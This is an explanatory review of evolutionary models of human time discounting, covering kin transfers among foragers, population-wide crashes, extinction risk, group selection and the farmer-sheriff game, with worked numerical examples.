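A small example with invented numbers separates the effects. People breed at ages one and two and have one basket of food each time. A newborn's chance of survival is 0.77 times the number of baskets it receives. Parents give everything away at age two, so they have a choice only at age one. Both populations are stationary, but the sexual one is smaller because it feeds its young less well. Less crowding multiplies its adults' survival by 1.14.

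| | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|
| Food a one-year-old parent gives to newborns | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Food she keeps | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Her newborns' chance of survival | 69% | 54% |
| Her own chance of survival | 40% | 60% |
| Her discount rate on food, per period | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The children do worse, and the parent becomes more patient because she is more likely to be alive next year. Halving the weight on children doesn't make her discount more, because the halving applies equally to this year's newborns and next year's, and so cancels out when she compares them.

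Rogers reached the opposite conclusion because he looked at a different trade. In his model, a mother gives up her own food now so that her daughter can have food later, so the relatedness of one half applies to only one side of the trade. In Robson and colleagues' model, a parent compares her own food at two dates. Sexual reproduction can make people reluctant to give to their children and still leave them patient about their own future, so it can't be relied on to explain why measured discount rates are higher than mortality.

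In the example, each extra unit of food improves a newborn's chances by the same amount. If each extra unit helps less than the last, changes in the size of the gifts could offset the gain in patience, so Robson and colleagues claim only that sex may reduce discounting. Parents may also get around the public-good problem, for example by falling in love or by cooperating for as long as their partner does. They would then feed their children better, face more risk themselves and, in this model, become less patient.

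### Do people share food as the models assume?

Hooper, Gurven and colleagues recorded who produced food and who ate it among the Tsimane', who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia (*Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, 2015). Their data cover 1,254 people in eight communities over an average of 14 months. Tsimane' children eat more than they produce for most of their first two decades. Adults produce a surplus from their late twenties through their sixties.

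Food flowed mostly from old to young. Fathers gave their children a net 1,107 calories a day on average, and mothers gave 177, not counting breast milk. These transfers peaked in the parents' thirties, at 1,737 calories for fathers and 1,042 for mothers. Grandfathers gave their grandchildren a net 223 calories a day, and grandmothers gave 117.

The researchers also compared 3,279 pairs of an older and a younger family. Need had almost no effect on giving between unrelated families. At a relatedness of one quarter, their estimates imply that the older family gave about 0.16 standard deviations more when the younger family's need was one standard deviation greater, and about 0.37 less when its own need was greater by the same amount. This is expected if people weight the benefit to a relative by relatedness and compare it with what they lose by giving.

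The study supports the assumption that adults feed the young, and that kinship and need together determine how much. It doesn't measure patience or confirm that gifts to each newborn rise until 45, as Robson and colleagues' argument requires. Total gifts peak earlier, but so does the number of dependent children, so the totals don't show whether gifts to each newborn also peak earlier. The pattern may not be universal. Hooper and colleagues cite data on the Ache of Paraguay in which young families seem to have a surplus and older ones a deficit.

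Gifts to grandchildren matter because they give older people a reason to care about their own future. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, estimated how large this reason could be. They combined birth, death and food-production rates for hunter-gatherers, horticulturalists and chimpanzees, and calculated how much the food that each age group shares could add to the growth of the group. For hunter-gatherers, the shares still to come after each age were:

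| Age | Contribution through births | Contribution through shared food |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 66% |
| 40 | 8% | 45% |
| 50 | almost none | 24% |

For chimpanzees, only 2 per cent of the potential contribution through food remains at 50.

Davison and Gurven were explaining long life and didn't calculate discount rates, but their figures imply some. If a woman of 30 contributed only through births, her own survival at 40 would be worth 8/37 of her survival now, a discount rate of 15 per cent a year. If she contributed only through food, the rate would be about 4 per cent. Women do both, so the rate should lie in between, and food should matter more as they get older. A theory that counts only births will therefore underestimate how patient people are in midlife.

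How much the food should count depends on who eats it. If everyone in the sharing group were as closely related as parent and child and always shared, the food a hunter-gatherer produces between ages 50 and 80 would be worth three to five extra children. With a relatedness of 0.2 and sharing that works half the time, it would be worth fewer than one. The calculation uses only women's production, and data on people over 70 are sparse.

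### Does patience follow the predicted curve?

The models disagree about which ages should be the most patient:

| | Children | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | patient | least patient | in between |
| Chu and colleagues | impatient at first | most patient | less and less patient |
| Mell and colleagues | impatient at first | patient | patient |
| Robson and colleagues | impatient at first | less patient than mortality implies | more patient than mortality implies |

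The broadest test, the meta-analysis *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023), combined 178 effect sizes from 105 articles on people aged about 7 to 83. On a straight-line measure, discounting fell slightly with age, with an effect of −0.059, so age explained about a third of one per cent of the variation. But the relationship was U-shaped, with more discounting among the young and the old than in middle age. That favours Chu and colleagues over Rogers, who predicted that children would be patient.

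Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to −0.01, which doesn't contradict the U-shaped curve. Where a study had compared separate age groups, they used only the youngest and oldest adults, which would hide a curve whose lowest point was in middle age. Early results also varied widely. The correlation was −0.72 in the first study, from 1994, and +0.30 in the second, from 2002.

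Single studies tend to be too small to trace well how discounting changes with age. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* reports a U-shaped curve across five age groups, with children and the oldest adults discounting most. But it had only about a hundred participants, and the only significant difference was between the middle-aged and the oldest. In Wan and colleagues' larger sample, older people were more patient than younger people.

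Even a well-established U-shaped curve would only modestly support the energy-budget explanation. Chu and colleagues expect discounting to be lowest at maturity or a little later, but they don't predict how deep the U should be, so both shallow and steep curves would fit. Children might also discount steeply because self-control takes time to develop, and old people because the tasks have become harder for them.

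A correlation between age and discounting can't confirm or refute Robson and colleagues' prediction, because the prediction concerns the gap between people's discount rates and their risk of dying. By the hunter-gatherer death rates they use, a woman who discounts food at 3 per cent a year is more patient than her mortality implies at sixty, when it is 4 per cent, and less patient than it implies as a young adult, when it is nearer 1 per cent. Patience that didn't change with age could therefore fit their model. To test the prediction, researchers would need yearly discount rates and death rates for the same people at each age. The discount rates they usually measure are well above mortality, even among the old.

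## Risks that strike a whole population

In 2009 Robson and Samuelson tried to explain why measured discount rates, some as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year, exceed the 1 to 4 per cent expected from mortality during human evolution. They argued that earlier models left out events such as epidemics and severe winters, which kill many people at once.

Newer measurements widen the gap or nearly close it, depending on the method. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33 per cent a year on average, but note that economists who fit models to whole economies usually arrive at about 5 per cent. Someone who discounted at 33 per cent would value $100 due in ten years at less than $6 today. Robson and Robalino doubt that people behave like this outside the laboratory, and suspect that experiments partly measure how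 hard the choices are to think through. They think a theory that produces about 5 per cent fits most estimates that don't come from experiments.

### Why shared risk slows growth

Suppose every adult has two offspring and then dies, and each newborn has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to breed. If newborns survive or die independently of one another, a large population multiplies by 1.2 every generation.

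Now suppose that 90 per cent of newborns survive in good generations and 30 per cent in bad ones, and that the two are equally common. Average survival is still 60 per cent, but the population multiplies by either 1.8 or 0.6 each generation. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 1.08, or about 1.04 per generation. After a hundred generations, ten individuals would typically have about 470 descendants, compared with 830 million when the risk was independent.

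Risks that individuals face independently average out within each generation, so the population grows at the arithmetic mean of the possible outcomes. When a risk strikes everyone at once, such as a fault common to every copy of a program, its effects multiply from one generation to the next, and growth follows the geometric mean, which is lower. The expected population is 830 million in both cases, but with shared risk nearly all of that expectation comes from very rare, long runs of good luck. If there is any chance that a whole generation dies, the population will eventually go extinct, however high its average survival.

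### Shocks common to all ages

Robson and Samuelson's main result concerns years that are equally good or bad for people of every age. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving year t, which is the same for newborns and adults. Let Φ be the growth factor the population would have if nobody died before the end of their breeding life. As in the case without shocks, Φ depends only on births per individual at each age.

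Deaths that remove the same share of every age group don't change the mix of ages. Once that mix has settled, the population multiplies by Φ S(t) in year t, and over T years by

Φ^T × S(1) × S(2) × … × S(T).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the long-run growth rate,

g = ln Φ + E ln S,

where E ln S is the average of ln S over good and bad years. Births affect only the first term, so selection favours the birth schedule with the highest Φ, whatever the shocks. One birth is worth Φ births a year later, and the discount rate is

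ln Φ = g − E ln S.

For a given birth schedule, crashes therefore don't make anyone less patient, because they lower growth without changing the trade-off between early and late births. If survival were average every year, the population would grow faster than it does, and the discount rate would equal that faster growth rate plus mean mortality. Adding mean mortality to the actual growth rate instead gives a discount rate that is too low.

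In a population with no long-run growth, the discount rate is −E ln S. Suppose everyone has a 0.98 chance of surviving an ordinary year, and each year there is a 4 per cent chance of a crash that halves that chance. The discount rate is then 0.020 + 0.04 × 0.693, or 4.8 per cent. The table compares this with a crash that leaves a tenth alive.

| Crash | Growth in ordinary years | Mean mortality | Discount rate |
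|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Kills half | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Kills 90 per cent | 9.2% | 5.5% | 11.2% |

In each row, the discount rate equals growth in ordinary years plus ordinary mortality of 2 per cent. This is why Collins summarizes the theory as saying that growth in good times is what matters.

The last row comes close to the rates that Robson and Samuelson wanted to explain, but people could not have children fast enough to recover from such crashes. Robson and Robalino estimate how fast a human population could grow if nobody died. Using birth rates from the Ache, they assume that a woman has 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45, which gives growth of 5.5 per cent a year. Since the discount rate is ln Φ, 5.5 per cent is also the highest discount rate those births allow, however severe the crashes. For a rate of 11.2 per cent, a woman would have to bear more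 than one child a year for thirty years.

Even a discount rate of 5.5 per cent may be too high for humans. The calculation assumes that shocks and ordinary deaths fall equally on all ages, but many children die of causes that rarely kill adults. If such causes killed 40 per cent of newborns, the effective number of daughters would fall from 0.15 to 0.09 a year, and the discount rate would fall to about 3.6 per cent.

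Robson and Robalino describe two kinds of crash, either of which would hold a population with a 5.5 per cent discount rate at zero growth. In the first, the population has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing half its members. Mean mortality is about 4.4 per cent, so the fact that the crash strikes everyone at once adds only about one percentage point to the discount rate. In the second, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a crash that leaves 3 per cent alive. Mean mortality is then only 3 per cent, and the shared risk adds 2.5 points.

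Their argument is therefore most distinctive if crashes were rare and extremely severe. As evidence that this is possible, they cite a genetic study which inferred that the ancestors of modern humans fell in number from about 100,000 to about 1,000 a little under a million years ago. But a single loss of 99 per cent in a million years adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the yearly discount rate, and the calibration requires a disaster of nearly that size every century on average. Robson and Robalino reply that events with a yearly chance of 1 per cent could easily go unnoticed in the geological record.

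### Does it matter that the risk is shared?

The gap between the last two columns of the table depends on how one measures mortality. If half the people alive in January die by December, the chance of dying is 50 per cent, but the continuous death rate is 69 per cent a year. The table's lower figures are averages of the yearly chances of death. Averaging continuous death rates instead gives 4.8 and 11.2 per cent, which exactly match the discount rates.

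Robatto and Szentes raised a related objection to the theory of shared risk. They showed that in continuous time, if birth and death rates don't depend on age, shared fluctuations in those rates lead to the same long-run growth as steady rates with the same average. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, found that the effect of shared risk varies with the type of risk and the ages it affects. Shared and independent risk generally affect growth differently when birth or death rates depend on age, for instance because individuals can't breed until they mature. But shared risk in births at young ages sometimes raises growth instead of lowering it.

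A pattern in the timing of shocks can also raise growth. Imagine a creature that breeds only at age two, with eight offspring in even years and none in odd years. Cohorts that reach age two in an odd year die out, while the others multiply by eight every two years, or about 2.8 a year. If the creature had the average of four offspring every year, its population would only double each year. Robson and Samuelson's proof that shared risk slows growth therefore assumes that each year's conditions are independent of the last. (The formula for the discount rate under common survival shocks needs only their long-run average, so it holds even if bad years come in runs.)

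Robson and Robalino think theory alone can't settle the question, and describe an experiment by Oprea and Robalino. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. She earned money for every box if it missed and nothing if it hit. In one version she played alone. In another, her choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, who all faced the same laser. People took slightly less risk when others shared the outcome, a difference about as large as the usual one between men and women. The result was similar when the others had chosen their own stacks, which suggests that people weren't just being careful with someone else's money. This supports the idea that people are averse to shared risk, although the experiment didn't measure patience.

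### Did ancestral populations crash often enough?

Hunter-gatherer populations in recent times have grown at rates they could not have sustained for long. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) compared ten small-scale societies. These were growing by an average of 1.6 per cent a year, with rates ranging from 0.2 per cent among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to 3.8 per cent among the Tsimane'.

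One explanation is a saw-tooth pattern, in which long stretches of growth end in sudden crashes, so anthropologists visiting at a random time would usually see growth. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, found this pattern in tax records of the Sámi, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in northern Norway and Finland in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year between crashes. War caused one crash around 1580. Another, from 1645 to 1655, followed rapid growth and coincided with reports of hunger and scarce game.

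Archaeologists usually estimate population growth of only about 0.04 per cent a year over thousands of years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, then generated the radiocarbon dates it would have left. The dates reflected the long-term average but not the swings. Slow growth in the archaeological record is therefore compatible with frequent crashes, but doesn't show that they happened.

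Gurven and Davison calculated how often crashes would have to occur to cancel population growth. For the Ju/'hoansi, it would be enough for child mortality to double once every 12 years. For the fastest-growing societies, disasters that multiplied child mortality by five and adult mortality by twenty would have to come less than ten years apart. Gurven told UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* that several of these populations had gone a century without a huge catastrophe. He and Davison concluded that a mixture of crashes, lower fertility and higher ordinary mortality was the most realistic explanation.

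The discount rate depends on the make-up of that mixture. If births were lower in the past, Φ was lower too, and so was the discount rate. If ordinary mortality was higher at every age, Φ was the same as it would have been with crashes. Gurven and Davison say only that discounting could have been steeper in fluctuating populations than the 2 per cent Rogers derived. If growth between crashes matched the growth they observed, adding adult mortality of 1 to 4 per cent to average growth of 1.6 per cent gives a rough estimate of 2.6 to 5.6 per cent for the discount rate. Even with the Tsimane' growth rate, the range is only 4.8 to 7.8 per cent.

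The crashes in the worked example also look too frequent. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of the settlement of Ice Age Australia and New Guinea, uses an estimate from vertebrates of a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe per generation, and assumes that each catastrophe kills about half the local population. With generations of 28 years, that is one crash every 200 years, not every 25 as in the example. This would lower the discount rate from 4.8 per cent to 2.4.

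A crash counts as aggregate risk only if it strikes most carriers of a trait together. If famines hit different valleys in different years and people move between them, much of the risk averages out. *Demographic synchrony increases volatility and extinction risk in human populations* (Hamilton and Walker, 2026) used 1,580 census counts of 227 indigenous populations in Brazil to estimate how much averages out. If births and deaths were independent, growth rates in a population sixteen times as large would vary a quarter as much, but they varied about half as much. By this measure, a population of 400 fluctuates like one with about 20 independent members.

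People in these communities clearly share many risks, although epidemics after contact with outsiders and counting errors may account for some of the variation. But larger populations fluctuated less than small ones, which would not have happened if everyone had shared every risk. If the same pattern continued up to a population of 100,000, that population would fluctuate about as much as one of 300 people with independent risks, and most local crashes would average out. The data are therefore better evidence for shared risk within a community than for crashes across a whole species.

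### When shocks affect some ages more than others

An epidemic may kill mostly children and a hard winter mostly the old. Robson and Samuelson show that if survival is equally variable at every age but isn't perfectly correlated across ages, discount rates fall with age. Their proof covers cases where the shocks to different ages differ only slightly.

Later births help a lineage much as diversifying helps an investor. They make more of its future depend on survival at older ages, and its growth fluctuates less when its prospects don't all depend on survival at one age. Small fluctuations reduce long-run growth by about half the variance of the yearly growth factor.

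Suppose a creature breeds at ages one, two and three, and its discount rate is 22 per cent per period when shocks strike all ages equally. Births at the three ages make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the present value of all its births. Its reproductive value then depends mostly on the survival of newborns (59 per cent), less on that of one-year-olds (29 per cent) and least on that of two-year-olds (12 per cent). Moving a birth from age one to age two puts more weight on the survival of one-year-olds, while moving one from two to three puts more weight on that of two-year-olds. The second move spreads the risk more, because reproductive value depends least on the survival of two-year-olds. If survival at each age varies independently, with a standard deviation of about a third of its mean, the discount rate is roughly 21 per cent between ages one and two and 19 per cent between two and three.

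This is present bias, but as in Rogers's model it doesn't cause preference reversals, because the discount rate depends on age, not delay. In Sozou's model, the discount rate falls with delay, because the longer a reward survives, the lower its unknown hazard is likely to be.

Different shocks can produce the opposite pattern. In Robson and Samuelson's counterexample, parents of every age have the same number of offspring, but newborns' chances of survival vary from year to year in ways that depend on the parent's age. When the discount rate is positive, each older age group is smaller than the one before, so most newborns have young parents. Moving births away from the youngest parents therefore spreads the risk most, which makes discounting weakest at the start of adult life and stronger later. Robson and Samuelson don't offer this case as realistic, but it shows that whether shared risk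 produces present bias depends on which deaths vary together.

### Individual death and extinction

In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a separate yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies next year's benefits by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would end her consumption. Someone who cares equally about all members of a family line, present and future, multiplies them by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M, because descendants receive the benefits that those who died would have received.

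They add a third case, a "selfish gene" that loses part of itself at each birth. They represent the loss by raising 1 + b to a power α between 0 and 1. With individual mortality of 2 per cent, a constant population and α of one half, the discount rates are:

| Whose benefits count | Extinction risk 0.1% a year | Extinction risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| A gene's lineage | 1.1% | 2.0% |
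| A family line | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The middle row seems to count the loss at reproduction twice. In a stationary sexual population, a person has two children on average, and each has a one-half chance of inheriting a given gene copy. Each copy therefore leaves one new copy on average, and its lineage doesn't shrink. The model's birth rate counts only one child per person, which already accounts for each child having two parents. Without the second reduction, the gene's discount rate would equal the family line's.

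The model also differs from Robson and Samuelson's in that it describes how someone who knows the risk of extinction should plan, rather than how preferences evolved. Natural selection couldn't have adapted people's preferences to that risk in the same way, because extinction ends patient and impatient lineages alike. Robson and Samuelson's derivation requires that some members of the population survive every shock.

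Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction, whether from climate change, pandemics or advanced AI, weakens the incentive to prevent it. For the family line in the table, raising the yearly risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent cuts the present value of a benefit fifty years away by more than a third. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

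Whether the paradox holds depends on how long the danger lasts. With a permanent extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the future is worth about 1,000 years of present welfare, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 111 years. With a permanent risk of 1 per cent, the future is worth 100 years, and the same proportional cut adds 11. But if the permanent risk is 0.1 per cent and there is an additional danger this year only, removing a 1 per cent danger is worth about 10 years of welfare and removing a 10 per cent danger about 100, so a greater temporary danger strengthens the incentive to prevent it.

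## Selection between groups and in strategic conflicts

In the models so far, a woman is equally patient whether she is storing grain for her children or helping to dig an irrigation channel for her village. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes, 2014) separates the two decisions. In its growth model, each generation inherits private capital, which parents saved individually, and public capital, which the group saved collectively. Private saving evolves by selection among individuals and public saving by selection among groups. Robson and Szentes conclude that private capital must earn at least 2 to 3 percentage points a year more than public capital. People would then be much more patient in collective decisions than in private ones.

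### Why a parent needs twice the return that a village needs

A simplified example shows how a gap of this size can arise. Suppose a village's population is constant, every couple has two surviving children, and the children live as well as their parents did, so an extra basket of food helps parents and children equally. A mother with a rare mutation saves one more basket for her children, and it grows to R baskets. As in Rogers's model, only half of the benefit goes to carriers of the mutation, so it spreads only if R is more than 2.

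Suppose the village makes every adult give up a basket's worth of work to dig the channel. Each couple gives up two baskets, and their two children gain 2R. The children will live under the same rule as their parents, so the whole benefit goes to people who continue it. A village with this rule outgrows one without it if R is more than 1, which is the golden rule for a constant population. The one half disappears because the father now contributes too. When a mother saves privately, half the benefit of her saving goes to the father's genes, whether or not he has saved anything.

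If the population grows by a factor of L each generation, the required returns become 2L and L, so the required private return is still twice the public one. That factor of two amounts to 2.3 percentage points a year with 30-year generations and 2.8 with 25-year ones. The gap widens if something else diverts a parent's savings from her own children. If thieves took half of all private capital and spread it over the whole population, parents would need a return of 4 per generation, and the gap would be 4.6 points a year with 30-year generations.

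Suppose 100 baskets today would become 150 in thirty years. The woman should refuse to set them aside for her own children, because she would need them to become 200, but she should support a channel that offers the village the same 150. If channels and private tools were equally productive, with output proportional to the cube root of each kind of capital, the village would end up with 2.8 times as much capital in channels as in tools.

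Parents stop saving at a required return of 2, so this figure determines what private capital earns only if they save something. Robson and Szentes themselves had raised the same caution about Rogers's interest rate.

### What the result needs from group selection

Selection among villages can produce patient public saving only if villages differ in their rules and keep them for at least the generation or so it takes for a channel's benefits to exceed the work of building it. Villages with better rules must then grow faster than the others or replace them.

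The next generation also has to follow the rule. Suppose every woman marries into another village, so that half of the adults who use a channel grew up elsewhere. If newcomers adopt local custom, nothing changes. But if the rule is inherited only genetically and is rare elsewhere, half the benefit goes to people who don't follow the rule. The channel must then return 2 instead of 1, and the gap between private and public saving disappears.

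Collins noted in *Economic cosmology* (2013) that group selection has had a revival in the social sciences, including economics. The standard objection is that selection between groups is usually too weak to overcome selection within them. People move between groups, which makes the groups more alike, and within each group, those who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it have more children in every generation than those who contribute.

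Suppose work on the channel is voluntary. Contributing reduces a person's number of offspring by 5 per cent, but if everybody contributed, the work would raise everyone's number by 15 per cent. An inherited tendency to contribute spreads only if that 15 per cent, multiplied by the share of the genetic variation that lies between villages, exceeds the 5 per cent loss. If a tenth of the variation lies between villages, the product is only 1.5 per cent, so the tendency dies out even though every village would be better off if everyone had it.

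The best reply is that public saving in Robson and Szentes's model is a collective decision. If everyone has to work on the channel, a member who would rather not contribute does as much work as her neighbours and gets the same benefit. Neither type becomes more common within the village, but villages with the rule have 10 per cent more offspring than those without it. Even weak selection between groups can then spread the rule, though it may take a long time.

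This reply assumes that the village can enforce its decisions, but members still gain by evading them. Robson and Robalino describe one case in which small societies overcome a similar problem. Hunter-gatherer bands divide the meat from large game almost equally among their members, although the best hunters may get the choicest parts. Robson and Robalino admit that it isn't obvious how selfish individuals could keep this up. Meat-sharing shows that a band can distribute today's food collectively, but it is weaker evidence that bands save for the next generation. Mobile foragers also probably had little public capital to save.

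Dividing decisions into private and public is also a simplification. In *The evolution of social discounting in hierarchically clustered populations*, Lehmann and Rousset (2012) consider families grouped into villages and villages grouped into clans. They ask how much an individual should discount a reward based on when it arrives and where its recipients live. One might expect a range of discount rates in such a population.

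### The farmer-sheriff game

Saving for children and digging channels both reward patience, but in a conflict, patience can make a person easier to threaten. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) uses a game between farmers and sheriffs to show how this vulnerability could select for impatience.

Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat and meets someone at random. A farmer who doesn't meet a sheriff invests some of her wheat in her field and eats the rest. A sheriff who doesn't meet a farmer just eats his bushel. When a farmer and a sheriff meet, they move in this order:

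1. The sheriff observes the farmer's discount factor, δ. He invests k bushels in the means of punishing her and demands a payment.
2. The farmer invests f bushels in her field and decides how much to pay.
3. One period later, she harvests A f^α bushels, plus a bonus g from the meeting, and makes the payment. (If the sheriff is a landlord, the bonus could come from protection or improvements to the land.)
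4. After another period, if she paid less than he demanded, he destroys A B k^α bushels of her wheat. B is greater than 1 because destroying wheat is easier than growing it.

If she pays d, the farmer's payoff is

1 − f + δ(A f^α + g − d) − δ² × (wheat destroyed, if any).

The sheriff's payoff is 1 − k plus the payment, discounted by his own discount factor. Fitness is the total wheat each of them gets, without discounting.

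The punishment comes one period after the payment, so the farmer will pay up to δ (her discount factor) times what she would otherwise lose. A completely patient farmer (δ = 1) will pay up to two bushels to avoid losing two, one with δ = 0.6 will pay up to 1.2, and one who cares nothing for the future will pay nothing.

Levine and colleagues solve the game algebraically. For a worked case, let α be one half, A = 1, B = 2 and g = 2.16, and let the sheriff be completely patient. He can demand 2δ√k, so he chooses k to maximise 1 − k + 2δ√k, which gives k = δ². The results, in bushels, are:

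| | δ = 1 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's investment | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Harvest, without the bonus | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sheriff's investment in punishment | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Wheat he threatens to destroy | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Payment he demands | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Farmer's total if she meets a sheriff | 1.41 | 2.65 | 3.16 |
| Farmer's total if she doesn't | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

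The farmer with a discount factor of 0.6 loses 0.04 bushels by investing too little in her field, but she pays the sheriff 1.28 bushels less. Part of the saving comes from her lower willingness to pay. The rest arises because the sheriff expects less from her and so invests less in punishment.

Whether impatience benefits farmers overall depends on how often they meet sheriffs. If sheriffs make up a share s of the population, the farmer's best discount factor in this case is 1/(1 + 8s). It would be 0.75 if one person in 24 were a sheriff and 0.33 if one in four were. The share of sheriffs grows when they do better than farmers and shrinks when they do worse. It settles at one in twelve, where the best discount factor is 0.6 and both farmers and sheriffs average 1.33 bushels a round. A completely patient farmer would average 1.26 bushels, and one with no concern for the future would average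 1.18.

Levine and colleagues prove that there is only one such steady state and that it is stable if the bonus is large enough. Their proof uses an approximation that works when farmers' discount factors are close together. Farmers evolve to be less patient when punishment is more destructive. Sheriffs evolve towards complete patience, because punishing requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit.

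The game doesn't predict a yearly discount rate, because its periods have no fixed length. A discount factor of 0.6 means a rate of 51 per cent a year if a period is one year, but only 1.7 per cent a year if a period is thirty years.

Levine and colleagues also cite statistical evidence that impatience is more common in economically unsuccessful families. That fits a model in which people vulnerable to extortion evolve to be impatient, but poverty could also cause impatience directly, as Mell and colleagues argue.

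### Why sheriffs have to know who is impatient

Suppose sheriffs can't tell farmers apart and treat each one as if her discount factor were 0.6. A completely patient farmer pays 0.72 bushels like everybody else and makes 0.04 bushels more from her field. A farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 refuses to pay because she values the later loss of 1.2 bushels at only 0.6. She loses 1.2 bushels to save 0.72. Patience spreads, and sheriffs raise their demands once they notice the change.

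The general proof follows the same reasoning. A completely patient player already chooses whatever gives her the most fitness against her opponent's action. An impatient player can do better only if the opponent treats her differently, which requires him to know something about her preferences. Impatience works as a commitment to refuse large demands only if the sheriff knows about it before he invests.

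The 2015 paper assumes that sheriffs can observe a farmer's discount factor. An earlier version, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011), explains how they might infer it. Other people don't learn how a farmer played until the end of her life. In the paper's example, if she invested 0.09 bushels in her field, they can infer that her discount factor was 0.6. Her children inherit that discount factor, so sheriffs demand less from them. The children therefore benefit from their mother's impatience, although she herself was worse off for it.

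If sheriffs could watch a farmer throughout her life, a patient farmer might pretend to be impatient, investing too little for a while so that they would demand less later. Levine and colleagues point out that only a patient farmer would do this, since building a reputation is itself an investment. They rule it out by assuming that sheriffs see how she has played only when it is too late for the pretence to help her.

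However, a mother who cares about her children would still have a reason to pretend to be impatient. In the worked case, a completely patient mother who farmed as if her discount factor were 0.6 would lose 0.04 bushels a round. If this convinced sheriffs that her equally patient child was impatient, the child would gain about 0.11 bushels a round on average. Halved for relatedness, that gain still exceeds her loss. The 2011 model avoids this by assuming that mothers care only about their own consumption, but the kinship models predict that selection would make them care about their children too. If many mothers pretended, sheriffs could no longer infer patience from how people farmed.

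Impatience is also an inefficient way to resist threats. A farmer who was completely patient about her field but known never to give in to a sheriff would average 1.43 bushels a round, compared with 1.33 for the impatient farmers, because sheriffs would invest nothing in punishing her. Impatience survives in the game partly because farmers can't inherit such stubbornness. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The farmer-sheriff game allows preferences to differ only in the discount factor, whereas Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya had proved in 2007 that stable outcomes must be efficient when people can observe one another's preferences and every possible preference can arise.

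Patience can also be an advantage in a conflict. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, the more patient side gets a better deal because waiting hurts it less. A patient farmer, by contrast, is at a disadvantage because she is waiting for a punishment. Impatience can still help someone whose continued cooperation others need. Levine and colleagues cite a model of the oil cartel OPEC in which less patient members have to receive a larger share of the profits to keep them from breaking the agreement.

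### Patient groups and impatient farmers

In Robson and Szentes's model, a woman can be impatient about private saving but patient about public saving, because the two benefit different people. A farmer in the farmer-sheriff game instead applies one discount factor to everything. Her impatience leads her to underinvest in her field, and it benefits her only because sheriffs respond by demanding less.

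Impatience helps a farmer but not the population as a whole. Total output would be highest with completely patient farmers, who invest the right amount in their fields, and sheriffs who care nothing for the future and so waste no wheat on punishment. Selection instead favours less patient farmers and more patient sheriffs. It also produces too few sheriffs, because they receive none of the bonus from a meeting unless they extort it. In the worked case, the best arrangement has about 56 per cent farmers and an average of 1.67 bushels per person, compared with 92 per cent farmers and 1.33 bushels at the steady state.

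Selection between groups would favour a village of patient farmers and impatient sheriffs, because it would outgrow a village at the steady state. But selection within the village would work against this arrangement, because a slightly more patient sheriff would invest in punishment, collect payments and leave more offspring than the other sheriffs. A binding rule on public saving avoids this conflict between the two levels of selection.

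## Historical evidence for selection on patience

The models so far show how selection could have shaped patience, but not whether it did in any real population. For selection to have made people more patient, people must differ in patience, children must take after their parents, and patient people must leave more surviving children. Economists have looked for signs of this in crop yields, household surveys and old loan contracts. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024) makes the boldest claim, that selection explains most of a fall in interest rates over seven centuries.

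### Do children take after their parents?

Stefanski and Trew use a Danish experiment and an international survey to estimate how much patience varies within a country. They put the standard deviation of yearly discount factors at about 0.005, so someone one standard deviation more patient than average has a discount rate about half a percentage point lower.

Children modestly resemble their parents in patience. *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences* (Brown and van der Pol, 2015) reviews earlier studies, most of which found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. It also compares Australians aged 16 to 25 with their parents, using a question about how far ahead people plan their saving and spending. Their answers were correlated, most strongly for the longest planning horizons. But about 95 per cent of the young people still lived with a parent, so shared circumstances could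 explain part of the resemblance.

Correlations like these can't separate genes from upbringing. Genes pass only from parents to children, so apart from chance, a gene for patience spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants. But people can also learn patience from teachers, neighbours or their own experience, so a society can become more patient even if patient and impatient people have equally large families. Stefanski and Trew's model works with either genes or upbringing, provided that children take after their own parents.

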